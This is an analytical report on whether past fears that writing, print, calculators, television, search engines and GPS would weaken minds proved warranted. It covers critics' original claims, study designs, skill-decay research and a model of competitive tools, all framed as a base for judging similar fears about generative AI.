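# Past fears about cognitive technologies: which were warranted, and what they imply for AI

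## The six alarms and what would make one warranted

A cognitive technology is a tool that stores, transmits or carries out part of a mental task. Writing, the printing press, the pocket calculator, television, the search engine and satellite navigation (GPS) are all examples, and critics accused each of weakening its users' minds. Generative AI, meaning programs that write, summarise and reason on request, now faces the same accusation. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, the protocol for a trial with college students, discusses the worry about AI alongside older ones about calculators and search engines. In each case, the worry is that a tool that spares people effort may also deprive them of the practice they need to develop their abilities.

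The oldest of the six alarms is in Plato's *Phaedrus* (about 370 BCE), where Socrates warns that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memory and will seem wise without being so. In 1481, a few decades after Gutenberg, the Venetian editor Hieronimo Squarciafico wrote of the complaint that an abundance of books makes men less studious. Handheld calculators appeared in the early 1970s, according to the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics' *Groping and Hoping for a Consensus on Calculator Use* (1999), and by the 1980s some American parents and teachers feared that children would never really learn basic arithmetic. In *The Plug-In Drug* (1977), the journalist Marie Winn blamed television for "a serious diminution of verbal abilities" (quoted by the education writer Alfie Kohn). The best-known indictment of the web and its search engines is Nicholas Carr's *Is Google Making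 Us Stupid?* (2008), in which he described feeling his capacity for concentration wear away. In May 2015, the Royal Institute of Navigation warned that people were losing basic navigation skills because they relied on electronic gadgets, according to grough's *Tech gadgets mean Britons are losing their way* (2015).

People who argue about AI often cite these cases but draw opposite lessons from them. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the hypothesis that AI erodes human knowledge, treats the past alarms as a series of confident predictions that proved false, and concludes that any new alarm deserves a lower starting probability. Carr looks at writing and print and finds that Socrates "wasn't wrong", only "shortsighted", because the losses did occur, but so did benefits he could not foresee. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a good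 deal of it is about what must happen for a fear to count as having come true.

The standard for calling a fear warranted has a large effect on any forecast. Forecasters take a starting probability from a set of past cases, called a reference class. That probability is the base rate, the share of those cases in which the event happened. With six cases, one warranted fear gives a base rate of 17% and three give 50%, so reclassifying a single case shifts the starting probability by about 17 percentage points.

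Which technologies belong in the class is also open to argument. The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, counts novels, radio and comic books among the technologies that alarmed earlier generations. But the alarm was often about something other than mental ability. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and she worried about their nerves, sleep and appetite. The six cases here all involve an accusation about memory, attention, reasoning or a particular mental skill. The recurrence of that accusation does not by itself show whether it is warranted. Vaughan Bell, interviewed by WNYC Studios about why these fears recur, said that their recurrence does not make every technology harmless.

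### The person with the tool and the person without it

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. *Offloading items from memory* gives the everyday examples of a shopping list, an online calendar and a calculator used to work out a restaurant tip. The formal definition, by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, is slightly wider and includes any physical action that lowers the mental demand of a task. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) mentions two examples, counting on the fingers and tilting the head to read rotated text.

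The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins with the point that a shopping list helps with a memory task by using other skills, here writing and reading, and does not change the shopper's memory. A full basket therefore shows how well the shopper does with the list, and someone would have to take the list away to test the shopper alone. Unaided performance is how well a person does a task without the tool, and it can move in the opposite direction from performance with the tool. IEET, the website of a technology-ethics institute, gives the example of multiplying 1,237 by 456. A person with a calculator can get the answer, 564,072, in seconds, while most people could not work it out in their heads.

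Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, apply the same distinction to AI: the person and the system together are often more capable, while the person alone may be less capable than before. An alarm about weakened minds is a claim about the person alone, so figures for output with the tool switched on do not show whether it is warranted.

Tools can also be sorted by what their users can do without them. The complexity scientist David Krakauer, writing in Nautilus, calls a tool complementary if practice with it leaves the user more able once it is gone. His model case is expert abacus users, who eventually calculate on an imagined abacus. He calls calculators and GPS competitive, and writes that without such tools "we are no better than when we started". The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts*, summarising him, makes the stronger claim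 that people are worse off. Someone who could never multiply large numbers in their head, and still cannot after ten years with a calculator, is no better off but has lost nothing, unlike someone who could do it at fifteen and cannot at thirty. The rest of this report uses "competitive" only for tools that leave the user less able after they are removed. Showing that a particular tool does this takes a measurement, which Krakauer's essay does not provide.

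A child who starts with the calculator and never learns long multiplication is harder to classify. She hasn't lost the ability, because she never had it, but she is less able than she would have been. This is why prior mastery, the skill a person had before starting to rely on a tool, comes up so often in the calculator dispute. In *Math*, Rothman (1986) described a small group of teachers demonstrating against calculators outside a Washington convention because they could weaken young students' mathematics education. Two years later, at a meeting of American state school chiefs covered by Mathis (1988), West Virginia's superintendent suggested that students master basic computation before being allowed to use calculators. Neither objection necessarily applies to adults who have already mastered arithmetic, such as an experienced accountant.

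### Narrow claims and broad claims

The alarms also differ in breadth. Some are narrow claims that a tool will weaken one ability, such as mental arithmetic or finding the way home, while others are broad claims that it will damage memory, attention or reasoning in general. Roger McKinlay, a former president of the Royal Institute of Navigation, made a narrow claim when he called navigation a "use-it-or-lose-it" skill in the journal *Nature* in 2016, as Canadian Geographic reported. Carr made a broad claim when he argued that the web was changing how people think, not just leading those who can search to remember fewer facts. Plato's Socrates made both kinds of claim in the same speech.

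Evidence for a narrow claim does not by itself support the broad one. If drivers who follow GPS cannot retrace their route, they may still be able to follow a legal argument. Supporting the broad claim requires finding a decline in abilities people don't use the tool for. Likewise, steady scores on a general reasoning test do not show that every particular skill survived, since one skill can collapse without changing the average much. A single alarm may therefore need separate verdicts on its narrow and broad claims.

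### Four questions for any alarm

1. Did the named ability change?
2. Did it change in the direction the critics predicted?
3. By how much did it change?
4. Did the loss matter once the tool was everywhere?

A fear is warranted if later evidence found the predicted effect and it was large enough to matter. It is overblown if the effect was absent, reversed, or much smaller or narrower than the critics claimed.

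Answering "by how much" requires a common unit, because one study scores arithmetic out of 40 and another times people through a maze. The usual unit is the effect size. *It's the Effect Size, Stupid* (Coe, 2002) defines it as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Suppose daily calculator users average 55 points on a pencil-and-paper arithmetic test, non-users average 60, and the standard deviation is 10. The effect size is (55 − 60) / 10, or −0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average user is then at about the 31st percentile of non-users, compared with the 50th if there were no effect. By a convention from the statistician Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels are rough and don't determine whether an effect matters.

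Whether losing a skill matters depends on how often the tool fails, how serious the resulting mistakes are, and whether other abilities depend on the lost skill. It also depends on how widely available the tool is. Losing the ability to do arithmetic mattered more before calculator prices fell sharply in 1974 and 1975 than in the late 1980s, when a calculator cost under $10, as the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* noted.

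A fear can be correct and still matter little, as an invented case shows. Shops begin to sell a kitchen scale that converts ounces to grams, and food writers warn that home cooks will forget how to convert in their heads. Ten years later, researchers give a conversion test to 2,000 owners, without their scales, and to 2,000 similar cooks who never had one. The owners average 49 points and the others 50, with a standard deviation of 10. With samples this large, chance alone is unlikely to have produced the gap, so the ability changed in the direction the food writers predicted. But their fear fails on size, because the effect size is −0.1, which puts the average owner at the 46th percentile of the other cooks. It also fails on consequence, because the worst outcome is a heavy cake and most recipes print both units anyway.

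The last answer might well be different if the same −0.1 effect appeared in nurses who convert drug doses by hand whenever a hospital's computers fail, because the importance of an effect size depends on context.

### What each kind of study can show about cause

All four questions assume that the tool caused the change, and some kinds of study used as evidence justify that assumption much better than others.

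With random assignment, researchers use a random draw to decide who gets the tool. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, so if their abilities later differ by more than chance would produce, the tool caused the difference. But researchers can't randomly withhold writing from half a country, and most trials last weeks, while the alarms are about effects over a lifetime.

A natural experiment uses an accident of timing or geography in place of random assignment. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) describes one by the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger. American children born early in the year reach the legal leaving age with less schooling than classmates born later, and their date of birth is a matter of chance. Angrist and Krueger compared the two groups and estimated that an extra year of school raised earnings by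 9%, while the plain association in the data was 7%. A natural experiment can support a causal conclusion if the accident was unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome. Even then, the result applies only to the people whose behaviour the accident changed, in this case those who left school when the law let them.

A cohort comparison measures people born in different years at the same age, such as ten-year-olds before and after calculators reached the classroom. It can show that an ability rose or fell across a generation, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because curricula, family size and much else changed over the same years.

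A correlation between heavy GPS use and a poor sense of direction cannot show which came first, or whether something else caused both. In Scientific American's *Your Brain on Google Maps*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci describes herself as so bad at finding her way that she opens the app almost daily in the small town where she has lived for years. A survey would count her as a heavy user with weak navigation skills, and so as evidence for the alarm. In her account, the weakness came first, and she believes her sense of direction has since improved somewhat because she now goes to more places.

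Much of the modern literature has this weakness. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) gathered 937 papers, 584 of them empirical, and found that studies that measured around 100 participants at a single point in time dominate the collection. A large effect from such a study deserves less weight than a modest one from a better-designed study. For example, the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, a guide to research on school programmes, ranks an effect size of 0.20 from a large randomised experiment above one of 0.90 from a small study that matched its groups instead of randomising them.

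### A real loss and a bad trade

Even if a fear passes on all four counts, including that people lost the skill, that the loss was large, and that it had consequences, it does not follow that they should have refused the tool. "Warranted" describes only the harm, and a decision about the tool must also consider its benefits. Žnidarič and colleagues collected only documented harms, and they state that their review therefore cannot support a claim about net effects.

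Calculators make the reasoning easy to follow because the trade is between uses of school time. David Pagni, an education professor quoted by the Los Angeles Times in the 1980s, estimated that a class might spend six weeks of a year on a single operation such as long division. He argued that cutting back would free four of those weeks for logic, reasoning or statistics. Pupils taught this way may well divide worse on paper. A critic who predicted this would be right, but the school could still be right to accept the exchange if it really taught the statistics and later mathematics did not depend on the missing drill. John Saxon, the textbook publisher who led the 1986 demonstration, disputed the second condition. He thought drill built the number sense a child needs to use a calculator intelligently. Evidence can address how much else pupils would lose along with the skill, but not the other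 part of the dispute, which was over what school mathematics is for.

The gains and losses can also fall on different people, in which case an average would not describe either group. Tufekci reports that practised map readers find the apps frustrating, while the apps opened up travel that she used to dread.

Even if we accept the loss of a skill, not everyone has to lose it completely. According to the Irish Examiner's *Sat nav age ‘has robbed us of natural sense of direction’*, McKinlay, who wanted schools to teach map reading as a life skill, pointed out that the US Navy had begun teaching celestial navigation again as a back-up to satellite positioning.

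## What the critics predicted, in their own words

To check whether a fear came true, we need to know what the critic predicted. Popular histories are a poor guide because they tend to turn complaints about bad books or idle monks into predictions about the human mind. The original texts contain fewer such predictions than their reputation suggests, and most are vague about when the harm would arrive and how large it would be.

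### Writing and print

In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, the character Socrates attributes the warning about writing to Thamus, a king of Egypt, who is answering the god Theuth, the inventor of letters. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, Theuth promises that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and give them better memories. Thamus replies that inventors are too fond of their inventions to judge them, and he predicts that writing will harm both wisdom and memory.

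In Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation of Plato's *Phaedrus*, Thamus predicts that writing will cause "forgetfulness in the minds of those who learn to use it", because people who trust external marks will stop practising recall. He also predicts that pupils will seem to know a great deal while remaining mostly ignorant, because they will "read many things without instruction". Researchers could test the first prediction by comparing how much literate and otherwise similar non-literate people can recall without notes, and the second by comparing what readers think they understand with what they do understand.

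It is unclear how much of this Plato believed. Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up Egyptian stories, and Socrates answers that only the truth of the words matters, not who spoke them. Socrates then allows writing one use, reminding people of what they already know, which retellings usually leave out. Diseases of Modern Life's *The Victorians had the Same Concerns about Technology as We Do* describes Plato himself as "gravely worried" that writing would erode memory, but the words belong to a character in a dialogue that Plato chose to write.

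Critics of print also used it. In 1477 Squarciafico wrote enthusiastically about the works he was having printed. By 1481 he was more sceptical and imagined the spirits of great authors arguing about printing in the Elysian Fields. Some praised it, some complained that uneducated printers corrupted the texts, and others feared that any work left unprinted would perish. His only remark about readers concerns men becoming less studious, which is a matter of effort rather than ability.

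Johannes Trithemius, a German Benedictine abbot, urged monks to go on copying by hand in *De laude scriptorum* (1492), but he also supported printing. Brann (1979), in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*, counts him among its most vigorous Renaissance advocates. Trithemius makes one claim about the mind in the Latin text, which Benecchi edits and translates in *Edition traduction et commentaire du De laude scriptorum de Jean Trithème*. He writes that scribes imprint a text more firmly on their minds because copying makes them linger over it. Researchers could test this by having one group copy a passage while another reads it. Print would take away this benefit only if monks gave up copying and did nothing equally slow instead.

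Trithemius made a numerical forecast about how long writing materials would last. He thought writing on parchment could last a thousand years and a paper book would do well to last two hundred, and he left later generations to judge.

Many popular lists name Conrad Gessner, a Swiss scholar who set out to catalogue all known books, as the first person to warn of information overload. An essay in Slate says he called the overabundance of data "confusing and harmful" to the mind. The phrase from his 1545 preface, as quoted in *Reading Strategies for Coping with Information Overload, ca. 1550-1700* (Blair, 2003), is "confusing and harmful abundance of books" and does not mention the mind. Gessner asked kings, princes and the learned to solve this problem. McMahon, on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, connects his distrust to the quantity of poorly written material.

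Two later complaints that Blair describes come closer to a fear about cognition. In 1685 the French scholar Adrien Baillet feared that the growing mass of books would make the following centuries as barbarous as those after the fall of Rome, unless someone separated the useful books from the rest. He was then halfway through a nine-volume collection of critical judgments intended to do this. Other seventeenth-century scholars believed that learning had declined since about 1600, and they blamed reference books and other shortcuts. Meric Casaubon recommended tireless reading of good authors instead. These scholars were objecting to cognitive offloading, but they blamed digests and fashionable methods rather than the press itself. Alphabetical indexes and encyclopedic compilations went back to the thirteenth century, and Vincent of Beauvais was already complaining in 1255 about the multitude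 of books and the "slipperiness of memory".

### Calculators and television

The fears about school calculators are easiest to find in a paper that rejected those fears. *Let's Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (Worth, 1985) listed three: that pupils would not learn the basics and their achievement would fall, that they would become dependent on calculators, and that using a calculator requires no thought. Worth was an education professor arguing for calculators in elementary schools, so her wording may make the fears sound cruder than they were. John Saxon's argument that drill builds number sense, for example, was more specific than anything on her list.

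The fear about basics is narrow enough to check with a pencil-and-paper test. Dependence is harder to score because the word has two meanings. A pupil who uses a calculator for 6 × 9 may be unable to work it out otherwise, or may just prefer not to, and the only way to tell is to take the calculator away. The claim about thinking is broader, and testing it would require problems in which pupils must decide what to calculate.

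Marie Winn's *The Plug-In Drug* makes the clearest cognitive case against television. Winn blamed the loss of verbal ability on the act of watching, whatever the programme, because viewing displaced talk, play and reading. Her argument leads to an unusually demanding prediction, that an hour of an educational programme should do the same kind of harm as an hour of cartoons.

Neil Postman's *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) is often mentioned alongside Winn's book, but it makes a different argument, that television turned news, politics, religion and education into entertainment. Postman wrote that he was inclined to believe that media change people's mental capacities, but that his argument did not depend on it. A study showing that viewers reason as well as anyone else would therefore not refute his main claim. Much of the other alarm about television was not about cognition either. The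 media historian Ellen Wartella, quoted in Slate, listed fears that television would harm radio, conversation, reading, family life and American culture. The panic Orben describes was mainly about whether television violence made adolescents aggressive.

### Google and satellite navigation

Carr opened his 2008 essay with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, pleading with the astronaut disconnecting its memory circuits, and said he could feel his own mind going too. His argument was about the web as a whole, though the essay's title mentions only Google. He thought that easy searching and constant distraction were turning him from a deep reader into a skimmer. In *Does Google Make Us Stupid?*, Anderson and Rainie quote his fear of losing the "quiet spaces" in which readers draw their own inferences. He believed habitual web users, himself included, risked losing their ability to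 concentrate and read contemplatively.

The essay in Slate criticizes Carr's article and others like it for citing no studies of how digital technology affects the mind. Carr had conceded that anecdotes prove little and that the long-term experiments had yet to be done. He did cite University College London research that found a good deal of skimming on research websites, but it did not test his prediction about what people would become unable to do offline.

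About five years before the Royal Institute of Navigation's 2015 warning about satellite navigation, the Dutch futurist Marcel Bullinga expected people to lose old skills such as reading paper maps while driving. But in the same comment, which Anderson and Rainie collected, he said he thought people would get better at choices such as picking a mortgage, and that the gains would outweigh the losses. McKinlay's later "use-it-or-lose-it" warning relies on the same mechanism as Thamus's prediction about memory.

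The table turns each text into a claim and suggests a way to test it.

| Critic | What would suffer | Who was at risk | Mechanism | Date or size | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thamus, on memory | Recall | People who learn to write | Disuse | None | Recall without notes |
| Thamus, on wisdom | Real understanding | Pupils who read without a teacher | Reading without instruction | None | Readers' confidence against their actual knowledge |
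| Squarciafico | Studiousness | Readers | Abundance of books | None | Hours of study with few or many books |
| Trithemius | Retention of a text | Monks who stop copying | Less time spent on each passage | None for memory | Recall after copying or reading |
| Gessner | No mental ability named | Scholars | Too many books | None | None |
| Baillet | The learning of a whole society | Later generations | Useful books lost among the rest | "Following centuries"; as bad as after Rome | No clear test |
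| School calculator critics | Basic arithmetic; mathematical thinking | Schoolchildren | Lost practice; dependence | None | Arithmetic and problem solving without a calculator |
| Winn | Verbal ability | Children | Viewing displaces talk, play and reading | "Serious", with no figure | Verbal scores with and without television |
| Postman | Public argument | The viewing public | Television favours entertainment | None | Comparison of public debates, not of individuals |
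| Carr | Concentration and deep reading | Habitual web users | Skimming and distraction | None | Comprehension of long texts offline |
| Bullinga | Reading paper maps | Drivers | Handing the task to machines | 2020, from the survey question; no size | Route planning on paper |
| McKinlay | Navigation | People who rely on devices | Disuse | None | Finding a route without GPS |

No critic who made a prediction about a mental ability put a number on it. That makes the predictions hard to refute, because a critic can count any decline as confirmation and a defender can dismiss the same decline as trivial. Predictions without a deadline are also hard to refute. Orben notes that people who doubt a technology panic often hear that the technology's true effects will become clear only with more time.

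### The 2010 survey

One forecast of the web's effect on the mind did have a deadline, 2020. Anderson and Rainie surveyed internet experts and other interested people for the Pew Internet & American Life Project and Elon University between December 2009 and January 2010. They asked each respondent to choose between two statements about 2020.

The optimistic statement began, "By 2020, people's use of the internet has enhanced human intelligence". It then said that people with unprecedented access to information would become smarter and make better choices, and it ended with the claim that Carr was wrong. According to Scientific American's *Will the Internet make us stupider?*, the pessimistic statement was that internet use had not enhanced intelligence and "could even be lowering the IQs" of most heavy users.

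Of all respondents, 76% chose the optimistic statement, 21% chose the pessimistic one and 2% did not answer. According to eWeek, the split among the 371 experts who regularly took part in these surveys was 81%, 16% and 4%. These are shares of people, not probabilities, so a respondent who thought the optimistic statement 55% likely counts the same as one who was certain of it.

The year 2020 has passed, but the wording makes it difficult to say who was right. If average intelligence had not changed, the pessimists would have been correct that the internet had not enhanced it, yet Google would not have made anyone stupid. The optimistic statement combines intelligence with good choices, and one can change without the other. A change in average IQ would not settle the question either, because comparing cohorts cannot isolate the internet's effect.

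Several respondents disputed what intelligence means. Alex Halavais of the Association of Internet Researchers expected people to be judged by how well they find information and solve problems, not by how much they can do in their heads. By that standard, a person's score should include what they can do with a search engine, whereas Carr was worried about how well people think without one. Carr, who also responded, stood by his claim but rejected average IQ as the measure. He expected intelligence to become less contemplative and more utilitarian, and to lose depth as a result. Stephen Downes of Canada's National Research Council thought people would get worse at rote memory and probably better at integrating and evaluating information, a view that doesn't fit neatly under either statement.

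The respondents volunteered, and Anderson and Rainie warn against treating them as representative of internet experts. Elon University described them as internet "stakeholders". One was Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who predicted that Google would make people more informed. Thamus's objection to Theuth, that inventors are too attached to their inventions to judge them, applies to at least some of the 76%.

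### Why the alarms repeat

Orben explains the recurrence of these alarms as a four-stage cycle. It begins when a new technology becomes popular and takes up a visible share of children's time. Adults then link the technology to some social change that already worries them. Many also believe in technological determinism, the view that technology drives society and nobody can steer it. In one study she cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped.

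Politicians then join in opposing the new medium, which lets them appear as protectors of children and can draw attention away from harder problems such as inequality. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comic books contributed to children's maladjustment. His work helped bring about restrictive legislation, but adolescent aggression remained a major problem. More recently, politicians have tended to pass the question to scientists, who gain funding and prestige by taking it up.

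The researchers then start almost from nothing, because they have no shared theory for applying findings about one medium to the next. At first they typically treat the technology as one thing and children as one audience. Later they ask which children are affected, by which content and in which circumstances, and eventually whether children's existing traits lead them to the technology rather than result from it. Film researchers were considering age and past experience by 1933, and radio researchers were considering age by 1941. Yet researchers studying smartphones and social media began again with the general question of whether the technology causes depression. A researcher was already complaining in 1951 that "we seem to go through the same stages".

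In the last stage, the evidence arrives too slowly to guide policy, and the old worry fades, unresolved, as the public turns its attention to a newer technology.

If Orben is right, alarm about a technology depends on its novelty, popularity and political usefulness, and should be a poor guide to the size of the harm. Television offers a partial test, because concern about it subsided as newer media arrived. The Slate essay argues that years of evidence linked heavy viewing to poorer concentration, while studies of the internet had found no consistent evidence of mental problems, yet the internet was getting the headlines. If the essay is right about the research, the technology with the smaller effect caused more alarm. But it names no studies to support the comparison, and the evidence on television is more mixed than it suggests.

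Worth repeats an observation by a fellow educator, D. E. Williams, that many people who questioned calculators in elementary schools had no reservations about putting a microcomputer in every classroom. Microcomputers can do arithmetic too, so if the fear had been only about machines that spare children the practice, it should have applied to both.

These cases show that alarm can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to harm, but not that the two are entirely unrelated. Orben argues from historical examples and does not measure how much alarm each technology caused or compare it with the size of the technology's effect. A proper test would need both measurements for many technologies, including those that alarmed nobody, which are the hardest to find in the historical record. Greater alarm may also reflect wider use. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940, so even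 a small effect per listener would have mattered more in 1940.

A critic's alarm is useful to a forecaster only to the extent that critics attack harmful technologies more often than harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that they attack 95% of the technologies that weaken an ability and 90% of those that do not. A forecaster who starts with a 20% probability of harm should raise it only to about 21% after hearing an alarm. If critics attacked just 30% of the harmless technologies, the same alarm would raise the probability to about 44%.

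The same arithmetic does not make an alarm evidence of safety. In the first example, the probability barely changes, but it does not fall. Orben expects a seriously harmful technology to appear sooner or later, and she wants researchers to be able to recognise it quickly.

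## Theories of when a tool weakens its user

Orben hopes researchers will recognise harmful technologies early, which requires some account of how a tool could weaken its user. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, one of which predicts that the user gains.

Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguished two ways a technology can affect thinking. Effects *with* a technology occur while a person is using it, and effects *of* a technology persist when the person works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of a pianist who may keep better time while a metronome is ticking but not after it stops.

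Fears that a tool weakens minds concern effects *of* the tool, the changes that remain after a person stops using it. Krakauer's complementary tools have positive effects of this kind, and his competitive tools have negative ones. But Salomon and colleagues argued that both these lasting effects and effects *with* a tool, which occur during use, depend on how mindfully the person engages with the technology. If so, the same program could leave one student with a new method and another with nothing, and "complementary" and "competitive" describe how a tool is used as much as the tool itself.

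### Losing a skill through disuse

In 1914 the psychologist Edward Thorndike made disuse, the mechanism behind Thamus's and McKinlay's warnings, part of a law of learning, which held that habits fade over time when people stop practising them. The best-known measurement comes from Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), who pooled 189 data points from 53 studies that tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reviews their results and re-runs part of the analysis. Performance had hardly changed within a day of training, but after a year or more without use it had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average trainee to about the 8th percentile of the group's original scores. The average loss was larger for cognitive tasks (1.15 standard deviations)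 than for physical ones (0.75).

The one-year figure has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. About half of the data points come from gaps of a week or less, and only about 2% from gaps of more than a year. In the detailed results that Tatel reproduces, three data points cover the longest gaps and average 1.27, not 1.4. The losses also don't grow steadily with time. They average 1.01 after one to seven days, 1.52 after eight to fourteen, and 0.65 after 29 to 90. Skills do not usually return by themselves, so these swings probably reflect differences between the studies. Some of the cognitive tasks, such as memorising nonsense syllables, were also very different from everyday thinking. When Tatel applied the same method to older studies of skills with a physical component, accuracy fell by only 0.13 in the first week.

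Later analyses agree that people lose unused skills but not on how fast. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* pooled 111 effects from research relevant to workplaces and found an average loss of 0.38, with no clear linear relationship to how long the skills had gone unused. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 1,344 effects from 457 reports, but covers only skills that involve movement. It found that accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month. People lost half of what they had gained in training after roughly six and a half months for accuracy and thirteen for speed.

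None of these rates applies directly to someone who uses a calculator. The studies mostly follow people who have recently learned a task, whereas an accountant may have practised arithmetic for decades. Tool users also rarely stop using a skill altogether, since they still add up a restaurant bill or drive a familiar route unaided. Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform the skill.

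It is also unclear whether people lose an unused skill or only lose access to it. The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork take the second view. Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, distinguish storage strength, or how well someone has learned a thing, from retrieval strength, or how easily it comes to mind now. In their theory, disuse lowers retrieval strength, but storage strength is assumed never to fall. Bjork and Bjork (2023) state this assumption explicitly in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*.

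Some of the earliest experiments on skill are consistent with this, although they had only one or two subjects. Hill learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested how quickly he could relearn the skill after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. Tatel, summarising such studies, reports that people relearned a skill faster than they had first learned it. A single test without the tool could therefore make a loss look more permanent than it is. Someone who navigates badly on the first day without GPS might do much better after a week.

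### Never building the skill

A child who starts using a calculator before learning arithmetic has no earlier skill to recover. The Bjorks' work on learning helps explain how a tool can keep a skill from forming, and why a teacher may not notice.

Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, argue that performance during practice is a poor guide to learning. Conditions that make practice go smoothly often produce little lasting learning, and some that slow it down produce more. They call these useful obstacles "desirable difficulties". They describe an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor (2007) in which students learned formulas for the volumes of different solids, either one solid at a time or with the solids mixed. A week later, the students who had practised with the solids mixed solved 63% of new problems, and the others solved 20%.

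Producing an answer is one such difficulty. People remember an answer better if they generate it than if they are shown it, so Bjork and Bjork warn that you lose a chance to learn when you look up something you could have worked out. When students do homework on a calculator, their correct answers can keep the teacher from noticing that loss.

The warning applies only if the learner *could* have worked out the answer. Difficulty doesn't help someone who lacks the necessary background, and Bjork and Bjork are explicit that the best level of difficulty depends on what the person has already learned. A six-year-old loses very little learning by using a calculator for 1,237 × 456, but loses more by using it for 6 × 9 after nearly mastering it. Their theory also implies that practice adds least to storage strength when an answer already comes easily. A half-forgotten answer is therefore the most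 worth struggling to recall, and presumably also the one people are most tempted to look up on their phones.

Disuse and missed learning need different remedies. An adult who has grown rusty may need only practice, but taking the calculator away from a pupil who never learned long division leaves them unable to divide.

### Reliance that feeds on itself, and effort set free

People choose when to offload, and they may choose badly. In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), Risko and Gilbert reviewed research on its triggers and consequences and proposed a framework based on metacognition, or people's judgments about their own thinking. These judgments can create a loop in which someone who doubts their memory uses the tool more, gets less practice, and then has more reason to doubt their memory.

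Storm, Stone and Benjamin (2016) tested one link in that loop. They asked two groups hard trivia questions and let only one group use Google. Both groups then answered easier questions with Google available. According to PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory*, people who had used the internet in the first round were more likely to use it in the second, and 30% of them did not try to answer any of the easy questions from memory. The experiment shows that reliance can spread from hard tasks to easy ones within a session, but not that anybody's memory got worse, since the people who used Google might have known the answers.

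The optimistic theory also starts from the fact that attention and memory are limited. A person who no longer has to hold one thing in mind has more room for another. Experiments with word lists give this some support. Young adults who had practised saving part of a list to an external aid remembered the *unsaved* words better. Older adults did not, although the aid still raised their total scores. So offloading frees effort, but some people do not use it for anything else.

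These mechanisms can all operate in one person at once, and theory alone does not show which has the most effect over twenty years. When their review appeared, Risko said there was little research yet on the long-term cognitive consequences of offloading, according to Cell Press material that Technology Networks republished.

### Krakauer's model

Krakauer's *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (July 2026) puts several of these mechanisms into a pair of equations. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the user. Competence is the person's unaided performance, and reliance is the share of the task's steps that the person hands to the tool. Two other numbers describe the tool. Availability is how readily the person can get at it, and transparency is the fraction of its working that a user can reconstruct mentally. Krakauer rates transparency high for a map or an abacus and low for GPS.

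Write *s* for competence, *x* for reliance, *a* for availability and *c* for transparency. The first equation is:

change in competence = *r*(1 − *x*)(*c* − *s*) − *mxs*

The first term is learning, which happens at a rate *r* only on the steps the person does unaided, and slows as competence approaches the ceiling *c*. The second term is decay, which happens at a rate *m* on the steps the person hands over.

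Suppose for a moment that reliance is fixed. Competence stops changing when learning and decay are equal, so that *r*(1 − *x*)(*c* − *s*) = *mxs*. Solving for *s* gives:

competence = *r*(1 − *x*)*c* / (*r*(1 − *x*) + *mx*)

If learning and decay are equally fast and the tool is fully transparent, a person who hands over half the steps settles at a competence of 0.5, and one who hands over 90% settles at 0.1. In Krakauer's baseline, decay is slightly faster than learning (*r* = 1.0, *m* = 1.2), which lowers both figures. The last column below uses the transparency of 0.25 that he assigns to GPS.

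| Share of steps handed to the tool | *r* = *m*, *c* = 1 | *r* = 1.0, *m* = 1.2, *c* = 1 | *r* = 1.0, *m* = 1.2, *c* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Starting skill appears nowhere in that formula. With reliance fixed, an expert and a beginner end up in the same place. History matters only because reliance is not fixed, and the second equation describes how it moves:

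change in reliance = *ba*·σ(*h* − *s*)(1 − *x*) − (*q*(1 − *a*) + *e*)*x*

Here σ represents temptation, an S-shaped function of competence that is close to 0 when competence is well above a threshold *h* and close to 1 when it is well below. In the baseline, *h* is 0.5 and the curve is steep, so temptation is 0.23 at a competence of 0.6 and 0.77 at 0.4. The first term raises reliance when the tool is available and the person has become bad at the task. The second lowers it, mainly when the tool is hard to get. The remaining letters, *b*, *q* and *e*, set the speeds.

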